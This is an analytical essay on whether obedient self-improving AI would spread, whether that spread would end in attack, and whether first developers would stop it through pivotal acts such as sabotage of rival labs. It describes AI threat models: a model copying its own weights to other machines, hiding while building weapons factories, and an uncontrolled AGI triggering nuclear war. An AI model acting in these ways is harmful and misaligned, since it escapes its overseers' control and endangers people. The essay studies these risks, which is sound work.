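# The spread of self-improving AI and whether its first developers would prevent it

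## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. If somebody has such a system and it obeys its owners, other companies and states might steal it, copy it or build their own, and sooner or later one of the holders might use theirs to attack the rest. The "first developer" is the company or state that first has such AI, together with the people who give the AI orders. The first developer could try to stop the spread by means ranging from withholding access to sabotage or force.

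Three claims are in dispute: that self-improving AI would spread and be dangerous if it did, that its first developer would take drastic action to prevent the spread, and that the AI itself could make the people in charge see the danger.

Seth Herd (2024) connected the three in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on LessWrong. Herd is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and LessWrong is a forum where much of that field debates in public. He assumed that alignment succeeds, whereas most warnings about advanced AI assume that it fails. He still found disaster "frighteningly likely", though he knew of good arguments that it was avoidable. His argument relies on four terms that writers use in different senses.

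### Recursive self-improvement

The idea dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Herd's question assumes that this condition is met.

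Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and treats it as a problem about returns on investment. A system uses its gains in intelligence to improve its own design, and the outcome depends on how much more intelligence it gains from each round.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) became widely known in 2026, and people began using it more loosely. Some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI that helps improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). By the looser definition, RSI has existed for years, because programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

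Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition of RSI as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was "not there yet". It also described a stage short of RSI, in which AI does most of the labour of AI research while people choose the directions and judge the results. The difference between this partial automation and full automation is larger than it sounds because of Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the steps nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines do the rest. Full automation removes that limit, and the pace then depends on the supply of computing power and how quickly the AI finds ways to use it better.

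Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort 1,250 recent papers partly by who or what checks an improvement before it takes effect. A person may review each change; an automatic signal, such as a test suite, may judge the changes while people audit the outcome; or the system may generate, check and apply its changes in a closed loop, without human review. The paper also distinguishes improvement against a fixed outside standard, which tends to level off, from improvement in which the system also rewrites the standard. It counts only a closed loop that revises its own standard as open-ended recursive self-improvement, and nearly all the work it surveys falls short of that.

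Herd's definition is stricter in another way. When a reader pressed him, he said he meant AI that needs "no humans in the loop" at all, even for physical production. His scenario therefore can't happen until robots of roughly human ability are on sale, which he expected within ten years. The reader had in mind a weaker kind of RSI, in which the AI does the research and plans the training but still needs a large cluster of commercial GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Such a cluster is hard to hide, and the attack Herd describes depends on hiding.

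### Intent alignment, takeoff speed and pivotal acts

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Paul Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns motive, not competence, so an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer likes them is still aligned in this sense. It also leaves out whether the operator wants anything good.

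Herd uses the term more narrowly still. In a comment on *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, he said he means, roughly, following instructions as the person giving them intended. He contrasts this with value alignment, in which the AI pursues the good of humanity regardless of who gives the orders. In the discussion of *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, he called value alignment "nigh impossible in the near term". An intent-aligned AI would serve a tyrant if a tyrant controlled it, and Herd is not alone in seeing a danger in this. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment before anyone can align AI with the values of society may leave the world at greater risk than before.

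Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, as described in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, a system of near-human intelligence redesigns itself and abruptly becomes superintelligent. This might take days or weeks, after which the owner's rivals would have nothing comparable. In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years. Several developers' systems improve at the same time, and the leader's AI is for some time only a little smarter than the people it works for. Herd assumes a "slow-ish" takeoff.

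Yudkowsky introduced the phrase "pivotal act" in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for alignment theory. It means an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He deliberately set the standard extremely high, so that researchers wouldn't call every useful project pivotal. Even curing cancer doesn't meet it. The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some fatal. Dealing one per cent more slowly changes nothing important, but a joker that keeps every ace from ever coming up would change the game, for better or worse. "Pivotal" at first covered catastrophes as well as rescues, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for rescues.

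The use that matters for Herd is narrower. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, argued that while few actors have artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability in every area), they must use it for some large act that prevents everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", which he doesn't recommend but offers as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would take. Andrew Critch, who criticises such plans in *Pivotal act intentions*, also has in mind a team that intends to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Some people now stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* was written to correct this.

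Here a pivotal act is a single drastic use of AI that permanently stops others from building dangerous AI. Preventive action is a wider category that includes pivotal acts but also measures such as a company guarding its own model.

### Herd's argument, step by step

Herd argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the averaged values of humanity. An AI that follows instructions also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its makers can correct it as it develops. Herd adds that even if this technical case is weak, it gives them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Herd concludes that the first AGI will probably follow instructions.

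The owners' options depend on how fast takeoff is. After a fast takeoff, they might have nanomachines that melt every rival's chips. After a slow one, they have to use ordinary means, breaking into other projects' computers to sabotage them and then watching the world closely enough to catch new projects. That attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war.

Herd thinks the owners may not try at all. They may lack the nerve, since taking over the world is "not for the faint of heart". An increasingly intelligent AI could explain to them what will happen if others get the same technology, but that may not persuade them. If a government is in charge, he thinks both an attempt and nuclear escalation are more likely. He calls it naive to expect governments to pass up world-changing power, and his median scenario is that a government seizes it. This fits poorly with his own heading, which predicts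 that the first AGI will probably not perform a pivotal act.

If nobody acts, more and more people will have self-improving AI. Eventually one of them will order it to hide, build self-replicating factories, use them to become more intelligent, and keep inventing weapons until it has one that will work with an acceptable level of violence. The factories can be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. This growth is exponential, so a head start matters a great deal, and whoever first commits fully to it will probably win.

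Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. In a repeated game, fear of retaliation can stop players from betraying each other. Herd's version is played once, because the loser can't retaliate, and the number of players keeps rising. More players make an attack more likely. If, to use invented figures, each holder independently had a one per cent chance of attacking in a given year, nine holders would get through the year without an attack about 91 per cent of the time, and a hundred holders about 37 per cent. Under the post, Herd added that scrupulous holders will put off giving such an order, so the first to give it will tend to be the worst of the holders.

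He also listed ways this outcome might be avoided. A few AGI owners with similar values could carry out a pivotal act together. Deterrence might hold, as it has so far with nuclear weapons, though only nine states have those. A loose coalition of AGI owners could keep the whole world under surveillance, which would greatly reduce privacy unless encryption can protect it. And if fear of the outcome spreads, people may work harder to prevent it.

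### The revised forecast

Herd asked his readers to prove him wrong, and later changed his mind on a point that most of them hadn't raised. In an undated edit to his summary, he writes that the danger now seems so obvious to him that the first group or groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before fully RSI-capable AI spreads, "even if it's risky". This reverses his forecast about the first developers but still relies on his view of the spread, because he expects the danger to motivate them. He doesn't say there whether the attempt would work.

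His conclusions at the end of the post are more tentative. He thought that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hoped that the danger would become "viscerally obvious" to the first people who talk with a superhuman AI and think about world politics. They would then declare a moratorium on building AGI, promise to share the benefits, and use their own AI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. Later they would have it solve value alignment and hand over control to a system that no longer takes orders from anyone. In the comments he said more bluntly that the AI would enforce the halt by finding and sabotaging foreign projects, perhaps with false-flag operations and assassinations. One reader observed that he was describing a pivotal act in more pleasant terms.

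The summary contains a forecast and the conclusion a hope. Herd asked for help judging how likely people are to "get their shit together" when the time comes.

### How such AI could spread

Most of Herd's argument does not depend on how the AI reaches new holders, but the route matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the spread. There are five main routes.

- Theft of the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. Whoever has the file can run the AI, given enough hardware. One reader of Herd's post worried about states such as North Korea and Russia, if weights stay as easy for governments to steal as they are now.
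- Open release, in which the developer lets anyone download the weights. Another reader pointed out that users can cheaply strip out whatever values the developer trained in, which leaves a system that obeys whoever runs it.
- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The copier needs access to the original's answers and never touches its weights.
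- Independent development. GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, Yudkowsky argued, so that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others can as well.
- Self-copying, in which an AI moves its own weights to other machines. An intent-aligned AI would do this only on somebody's order or by mistake, though the order to hide and grow might well include it.

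A developer can close some of these routes on its own by guarding its weights, declining to release them, and limiting who may query the model. These measures don't stop a rival laboratory from developing a system capable of RSI through its own research. To block independent development, the first developer has to reach an agreement with its rivals or act against them, which is why pivotal acts recur in the argument. A closed loop would also make theft more serious, because the thief would get a system that can do the research to build its successor, rather than just a product, as with today's weights.

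### Which evidence bears on which claim

Nobody has yet had AI of the kind Herd describes, so all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to different claims.

Researchers can study the spread itself by measuring how far followers trail the leader and how much it costs them to reproduce what it has done. To judge whether the spread would end in an attack, they rely on arguments about offence and defence and on game-theory models, whose results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. The same models are relevant to prevention because they can show when striking first would be advantageous.

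Whether real people would then prevent the spread of self-improving AI is a question about conduct. The nuclear record is the nearest precedent, because the United States was once the only country with the bomb and had to decide what to do about the Soviet programme. The actions of AI companies and governments so far are closer in subject, but the stakes have been lower. Surveys, interviews and simulated crises can ask people directly what they would do at higher stakes, but their answers have no real consequences.

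Experiments in which people take advice from a model or argue with one are relevant to the claim that AI could help its owners see what they had missed. These experiments can show whether a model changes someone's mind, but not whether a head of government who has changed his mind would then give the order to act.

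## Arguments that the spread would end in disaster, and the replies

Herd expects that if many people own self-improving AI, one of them will start a war because of what an attacker stands to gain. A state that fires nuclear weapons at another nuclear power can expect ruin in return. But in the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argued that an AI owner who builds up in secret and strikes first could be fairly sure of surviving and prospering. Such an owner would also hardly need allies or trading partners, because his AI would do its own research and run its own factories.

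### A dilemma played once

Because Herd's dilemma is played only once, nobody can count on punishing an attacker afterwards. Fear of being attacked therefore gives even an owner who wants peace a motive to strike first, and each new owner adds one more possible attacker.

One reader objected that real conflicts nearly always have a next round, and that an aggressor has to reckon with everyone else combined. Herd agreed that no such one-off game exists today, but he thought self-improving AI would come frighteningly close to creating one, since a surprise attack might leave no rival able to respond.

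Herd expects the least scrupulous owner of self-improving AI to move first. If so, the goodwill of the average owner offers little protection, and each new owner may be worse than all the existing ones. Herd says unchecked spread would eventually put such AI in the hands of "teenagers and other malcontents".

The number of holders makes a bigger difference over a decade than over a single year. Suppose again, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of attacking each year, whatever the others do and whatever happened before. The chance of no attack by any of *n* holders in *T* years is then 0.99 raised to the power *n* × *T*. The second column of the table gives the result for ten years, and the other two columns each change one assumption.

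| Holders | 1% a year throughout | 1% at first, halving every year | Either 0% or 2% a year, with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 94% | 77% |
| 9 | 40% | 83% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.004% | 13% | 50% |

A constant rate of attack is a strong assumption, because it makes an attack certain in the long run, however low the rate and however few the holders. If the rate halves every year, most of the danger comes early, and a group that survives the first decade will probably survive the next. The rate might fall as holders build defences and learn to trust one another, or rise as weapons improve and less careful people get hold of the AI.

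The assumption that holders act independently is no safer. If all the holders responded to the same crises, so that in any year either all of them attacked or none did, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 90 per cent for any number of holders. But fear can also spread from one holder to the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unfounded. In that case each new holder makes the existing ones more dangerous, and the true chances are worse than those in the second column.

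The last column assumes that nobody knows the rate. The average is still 1 per cent, but a hundred holders have an even chance of a decade without disaster, because the rate may be zero. The figure of 0.004 per cent depends on the 1 per cent estimate, and nobody has grounds for much confidence in that estimate. The direction of the effect is more certain, since additional holders raise the risk under every assumption here except perfect correlation.

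All these figures count attacks, and an attack can fail. Whether it would depends on the means available to each side.

### Tyre's conditions for a pivotal act

Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, asked when dangerous AI would have to be stopped from being built, and when defending against it afterwards would be enough. His answer depends on three properties of the conflict.

Whether the spread of self-improving AI would end in disaster depends partly on whether the technology makes attacking easier than defending. If defending is as easy as attacking, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

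Another question is whether intelligence matters more than resources. Tyre imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to match the other. If it needs only a modest number, then people and their less intelligent but loyal AIs, who start out with most of the world's factories, can hold off a more intelligent enemy. If it needs an absurdly large number, being even slightly less intelligent is nearly fatal.

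The remaining property is how hard it is to get started. Nuclear weapons heavily favour the attacker, but making them takes scarce uranium and a long, difficult process, which is why the world has been able to keep the number of nuclear powers to about nine. Nobody could enforce a ban on a similarly powerful weapon that anyone could make at home.

Tyre combines the three into one condition. A pivotal act is needed if powerful AIs in conflict end up using methods that either favour attack over defence or reward intelligence over resources, and that someone can also develop cheaply or quietly. Otherwise, many roughly aligned AIs could fend off even the world's most powerful system, provided that it isn't too far ahead of the next best and that the AIs don't collude.

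Tyre thinks the condition will probably hold, because conflict drifts towards such means. Defenders have to hold every front, while an attacker picks the one where attack is easiest. If nine technologies out of ten favour the defender, the attacker uses the tenth. Tyre calls this adverse selection, and he applies it to intelligence as well: a clever but poor attacker will look for the one field in which cleverness is enough, and use what it gains there to become rich. The balance between attack and defence also changes with technology. The stirrup made mounted knights supreme, and longbows and firearms later ended their supremacy. Each new generation of AI would find new technologies that could shift the balance again, perhaps within months, so a balance that favours defence today might not last.

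Tyre records two pieces of evidence against his own argument, both suggested by a reader. Russia could choose any avenue of attack against Ukraine and still failed to crush it. German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. An attacker who is free to choose the front can evidently win there without winning the war. Tyre answers, without much confidence, that aggressors usually want to take things rather than annihilate their victims, and that history is full of even contests because lopsided ones are decided before they begin. He suspects that AIs would fight total wars more often than people do, since they might want to eliminate all future competition.

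That answer fits an AI with its own aims better than it fits Herd's case. An AI that obeys its owner is fighting for a person, who usually wants the planet to be habitable and people to be alive afterwards. Such an attacker has some of the usual reasons for an aggressor to show restraint, which limits the means it would use.

According to Herd, Steven Byrnes's October 2022 LessWrong post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* reaches similar conclusions but concentrates on AI that nobody controls, and on all-out attacks in the near term, before societies have strengthened their networks and institutions. The central danger is that such an AI provokes a full nuclear exchange between states. It could do this without new weapons or hidden factories if it found a way to set off weapons that other people already have.

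Herd finds this scenario less likely than his own because he expects AI to mostly follow instructions and the first groups that control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks. The second reason applies only to those first groups. By Herd's own reasoning about the worst owner, it weakens as more groups gain control of AI, so the attack that Byrnes worries about becomes more plausible after the spread.

### Whether defenders could keep up

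Scholars of war use "offence-defence balance" to mean how much an attacker must invest to win compared with a defender, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Herd thinks physics favours the attacker, because setting off a huge explosion at a chosen spot takes far less effort than building something that can survive it.

One of Herd's readers replied that everybody else will have AI too, with far more resources behind it, and that both sides can grow exponentially. Herd answered that the sides won't use AI equally, because a ruthless owner will go all out at once while better people will hesitate to turn the moon into an arms factory or upend the world's power structure. This reply concedes that the tools might be equal and rests the argument on character instead, with the attacker winning by being readier to use them. Herd added that the real dynamics are more complex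 and that "the reality is unknown".

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a fuller case for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which answers a scenario where a disobedient superintelligence wipes out humanity by 2030. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can fit every building with air filters and sensors. He estimated that cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immune responses could together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. In computing, he expects defence to win eventually, once developers have tools that find every important bug before they release their code. He thinks even imperfect defences could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position,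 if an attack had a high chance of partly failing.

Buterin's case holds only if local authorities run their own physical security, the attacker cannot hack all of it at once, and people still want to defend themselves. He also thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore treats some spread of AI as a protection, which is nearly the opposite of Herd's view.

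Researchers disagree about how large a lead one AI developer could have before others could no longer defend against its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, defended it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He feared that defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of something they had missed or sabotage their preparations, and he said he would feel better with several companies within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that six months seems fine when large physical projects take years. Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a gap in months is a poor measure. The top companies have been within a few months of one another, with fairly interchangeable products, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could separate systems of vastly different power. The public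 might then have to rely on one company's AI for protection from that same AI.

This disagreement matters for Herd's scenario, which assumes a fairly slow takeoff and many owners, the conditions under which Buterin expects defence to work. The danger is that one owner gets far ahead in secret. If industrial output doubled every month, to take another invented figure, an owner who began six months before anyone noticed would have 64 times the output he started with. How that compares with the whole world's industry depends on how much he started with, and Herd gives no figures for that.

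Evidence from existing AI is thin and concerns much weaker systems. In computer security, an attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to fix them all, but most attacks take several steps, any of which the defender may detect. The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers both points and reaches no conclusion about which side will have the advantage in future. It also describes a US government contest in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend computers in live competitions. When a defence counted as successful only if the service also stayed up, the two sides' success rates did not differ significantly. That result undercuts the idea that attackers always have the advantage, but the two sides worked under the same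 constraints, whereas real defenders such as hospitals are often slow to install available patches.

The outlook is worse in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) states a "single domain theorem" that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails, however many layers it has. The theorem is true almost by definition. The hard part is finding out whether winning in any single domain would be sufficient, and the example of the German submarines suggests that this is true of fewer domains than one might fear.

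In the same analysis, the Observatory pointed out that an AI that obeys a company or a police force has to act within its owner's legal powers, while an attacker's AI can break into computers, steal money and manipulate people. Defenders get advantages in return, such as public money, credibility and help from the authorities. The Observatory was left uncertain which side would win. Herd, commenting on the analysis, thought such defences might work against AI of roughly human ability but would gain only months to years against AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

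### Deterrence and the nuclear example

Nuclear weapons favour attack about as strongly as anything can, yet the nine states that have them have never used them on one another. These states have held them for a combined total of about 500 years. If each state had carried the 1 per cent yearly risk from the earlier example, the chance of no such attack in that time would have been less than one in a hundred. Deterrence has evidently kept the risk lower than that, unless these states have been extraordinarily lucky.

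One of Herd's readers went further and argued that more players make deterrence stronger, since an aggressor then faces a larger coalition. Herd conceded that retaliation becomes more certain with more nuclear powers, and he thought that recreating mutual destruction among AI owners might even be a workable strategy. But he objected that AI may allow subtler attacks that the attacker could expect to survive unharmed. A threat to retaliate also requires someone to be left to carry it out.

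Nuclear deterrence might keep working after AI arrives. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon argues it would, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or stop missiles. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, concludes that if deterrence holds, the winner of the AI race would not "rule the world". If AI does undermine deterrence, the institute says, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

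Fearon's view is only partly reassuring, because he also warns that AI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people, according to the summary in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear deterrence works on governments with cities to lose, but much less well on a small group that nobody can locate, and Herd expects such groups to be among the last holders to appear. Rendall and colleagues doubt that deterrence is permanent even among states. They describe its eventual failure as a statistical near-certainty, which is the constant-rate argument, and they think that decades without nuclear war have made people complacent.

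### Joint policing and shared gains

A few holders could cooperate to police the rest. Tyre describes a lattice of AIs that punish any member that breaks the rules against destructive acts. Each AI has a reason to support the arrangement as long as none could overthrow it. Herd's hope for a joint pivotal act relies on similar cooperation.

But policing has to detect hidden factories, and that probably means watching everyone. A reader of Herd's post thought nobody should be more than 70 per cent confident that universal surveillance would work even technically. He asked what would happen in failed states and other places where no authority can enforce anything, and called such surveillance arguably the least popular policy in the world. The Observatory's legal analysis adds that a police force can normally act only after somebody breaks a law and only on its own territory, while an army that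 acts abroad risks starting a war. Anyone who proposes joint policing also accepts Herd's main point, because they want several holders instead of one to stop further spread, which would be unnecessary if unlimited spread were safe.

Another reader suggested weakening the motive to attack. If AI makes the world much richer, as the engineer Eric Drexler has argued, its owners could share the gains so widely that nobody would have much to win by fighting. Herd thought this would "definitely help reduce the urge to strike first". It might keep a small group of owners stable long enough for them to stop others from joining. He didn't think it would restrain people who attack for irrational reasons.

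Sharing wealth generously could change the structure of the game. *The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) describes the race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back and will race only if it believes the others are racing. Inspection can remedy a trust dilemma, though not a Prisoner's Dilemma, by letting each side see that the others are holding back. The paper's model assumes informed and rational states, and it covers the decision to build superintelligence rather than attacks by people who already have it. Sharing could turn Herd's game into a trust dilemma for every owner who prefers a large, safe share to taking everything at some risk. It wouldn't do so for an owner who wants power over other people, because a larger share of the wealth can't provide that.

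### Limits on computing power

Advanced AI needs advanced chips, which few factories can make. A reader of Herd's post argued that the world could halt AI for decades just by controlling those factories, without watching everybody. New chips could require a regular supply of single-use permission codes, so stolen chips would be useless to a thief. In Tyre's terms, such controls would make the dangerous technology expensive and conspicuous, so half of his condition would no longer hold.

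Herd doubted that any lock on the chips would hold against a skilled government that physically possessed them. He also thought that enough computing power for AGI probably exists already, because algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware and the same chips can do more every year. The reader disputed that rate, putting the gain in efficiency at about tenfold since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected progress to slow if chip-making stood still.

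Both sides could be right about different periods. Chips could limit the number of serious attackers while an attack requires a large commercial cluster. Herd's attacker escapes this limit only once robots can build factories that make their own chips. Herd worried that, while a secret build-up remained impossible, people might grow complacent and let AI of roughly human ability spread widely, so that many would already have it when the limit disappeared.

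### If an attack can win, so can prevention

One comment on Herd's post pointed out a conflict between two of his claims, that whoever attacks first will probably win and that a pivotal act would be difficult. To win, an attacker has to stop everyone else from building new AI that could displace him, and an attack that does this is a pivotal act. So either pivotal acts are feasible, or an attacker may beat every existing rival and still lose his position to the next AI somebody builds, which makes attacking much less tempting.

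Herd accepted most of this. He wrote that the same capabilities do enable both, but he was concerned that nobody would use them for a good purpose. Decent people in charge of AI may put off a feasible act because it is bloody and dangerous, until the only remaining option is even bloodier, or until the worst person with the same capabilities does it for his own ends.

The reply saves Herd's argument but changes what he has to show. He can no longer argue that the first developer is unable to prevent the spread, and must argue instead that it will refuse to accept consequences that some later holder will accept. The passage of time doesn't solve this problem for him, because the first developer's AI keeps improving too. Unless a rival secretly overtakes it, the first developer should be the first able to carry out a pivotal act, while there are still few other holders to stop. Herd's prediction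 of disaster then depends on the developer choosing not to act at that point, whether because of moral objections, fear of war or respect for the law.

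## Arguments about whether the first developers would act

A company that wanted to stop everyone else from building self-improving AI would have to commit serious crimes against its competitors, many of them abroad. A government could take the same actions legally under its own laws and with military support, but would be more likely to start a war. Herd's forecast of a pivotal act applies to both companies and governments, but the reasons for doubting it are different for each.

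### Companies

Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* lists ways a company could forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. It could hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone. It could generate media campaigns until the law closed its competitors down, or demonstrate one of these powers and tell the others to stop "or else". Most of this is illegal almost everywhere, and a company that did it to every rival would eventually be attacking a foreign government's project.

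The company's own government can also arrest its managers and cut off its electricity. One reader of Critch's post asked what the team would do after melting the world's GPUs. The reader argued that every government would treat the team as an enemy and that countries would rebuild the chip factories. To make the halt last, the team would need AI that could defeat every army, and would then have to become the government or win over the existing ones. Someone suggested nanomachines that only destroy GPUs and are very hard to eradicate. The reader thought people would find ways around whatever definition of "GPU" the machines used.

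To prevent the spread of self-improving AI, a company needs either its government's consent or AI strong enough to defy all governments at once. If it has that consent, the decision is effectively the government's.

Staff are another obstacle. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) points out that a chief executive would be unnerved to employ people willing to violate property law and national borders for the greater good. One of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. The people a company would rather hire might refuse to take part or call the police. This matters less if the plan needs fewer people. An AI that reliably follows instructions can do the work of engineers who would have objected, so staff dissent becomes a weaker check just as a pivotal act becomes feasible.

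Critch also wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts, and that every successful research group he had talked to was unconvinced. This is some evidence that they would not act, but a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to tell him. None of these companies then had AI that could carry out a pivotal act, and Herd's forecast is about people who change their minds once they have such AI.

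### States

A government has spies, soldiers and legal power over the companies on its territory. Herd thinks it is also more willing to take risks. But the rivals that matter most to the United States or China have nuclear weapons, and they might see an attack on their data centres as the start of a war.

A government's willingness to risk that depends on what its leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes its finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

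Clark saw a dilemma in this for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but not telling them seems crazy. Herd's hope faces the same problem, because an AI that convinces its owners that the technology could decide the fate of the world gives them the belief that makes an attack most tempting.

Even a government with that belief would have trouble knowing when to act. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of their abilities are often inaccurate. Two states may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and both may go to war expecting to win. One may not know that the other has already hacked its systems. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify a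 war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

This uncertainty might restrain a cautious government, which could wait for a clearer sign. But *Promoting Stability* predicts that each side will watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a government in that state of mind may treat an ambiguous report as its last chance to act.

Some analysts doubt that anything drastic would be necessary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power by finding valuable tasks that it does more cheaply than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the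 United States to make its own AI industry more resilient, develop counters to adversaries' AI weapons, and concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. A government that took this advice would let the spread happen and prepare for it. The advice looks good if defence and deterrence still work against those who get the technology later, but very bad if Herd is right that a hidden attacker can defeat both.

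CNAS does not rule out force, however. It recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and it wants the United States to be ready to steal the technology if China gets it first. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in a blog post, *Look who wants to start another war!*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS went further at an online event. He said that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the CNAS report suggests strikes and was widely criticised as reckless, but the report's own summary recommends only an exercise.

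Stokes was discussing how to stop a rival from developing self-improving AI first, which is a different problem from Herd's. A state that already has self-improving AI has better means and perhaps more time, but it also has to stop many more projects than those of one country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that experts' estimates of the likelihood of preventive war vary dramatically, with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme.

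### Why somebody might act anyway

The obstacles above are the ones people see before they have the AI. Herd expects the danger to become obvious to whoever has it, and a reader of Critch's post gave a reason why it might. Finding that its AI can destroy every competing project would give a team three reasons to act soon: other teams are probably close behind, AI is improving fast, and the existing rules are too weak, since they didn't stop that team.

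Another reader objected that any sensible team would have worked most of this out long before. The reader added that if the AI had only spent a month finding bugs and writing something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, that would hardly prove that AI was improving very quickly. The objection is fair as a point about evidence, but it is less convincing as a prediction about people, because many people ignore a danger until it is in front of them.

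A simpler argument about states is that governments like power. Herd relies on it without giving any cases, and it generalises about governments that have never had a weapon like this. The language used about the AI race gives it some support. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A government that believes the slogan has a reason to cripple its rivals' AI projects even if it thinks AI is safe.

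Such a government would probably call its action defence, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. Sabotage of a foreign laboratory looks the same whether the saboteur fears an AI catastrophe or wants to keep its lead. Herd's forecast that the first developers will try to stop others could therefore come true even if no one in charge is worried about AI risk.

A state's motive for acting would affect what it did afterwards. A state that feared the technology would have reason to stop every project, including those of its allies, and to be careful with its own. A state seeking dominance would sabotage its enemies but might well share the AI with allies or let its own companies sell it, in which case the number of holders would keep growing. It would also be slower to give up control.

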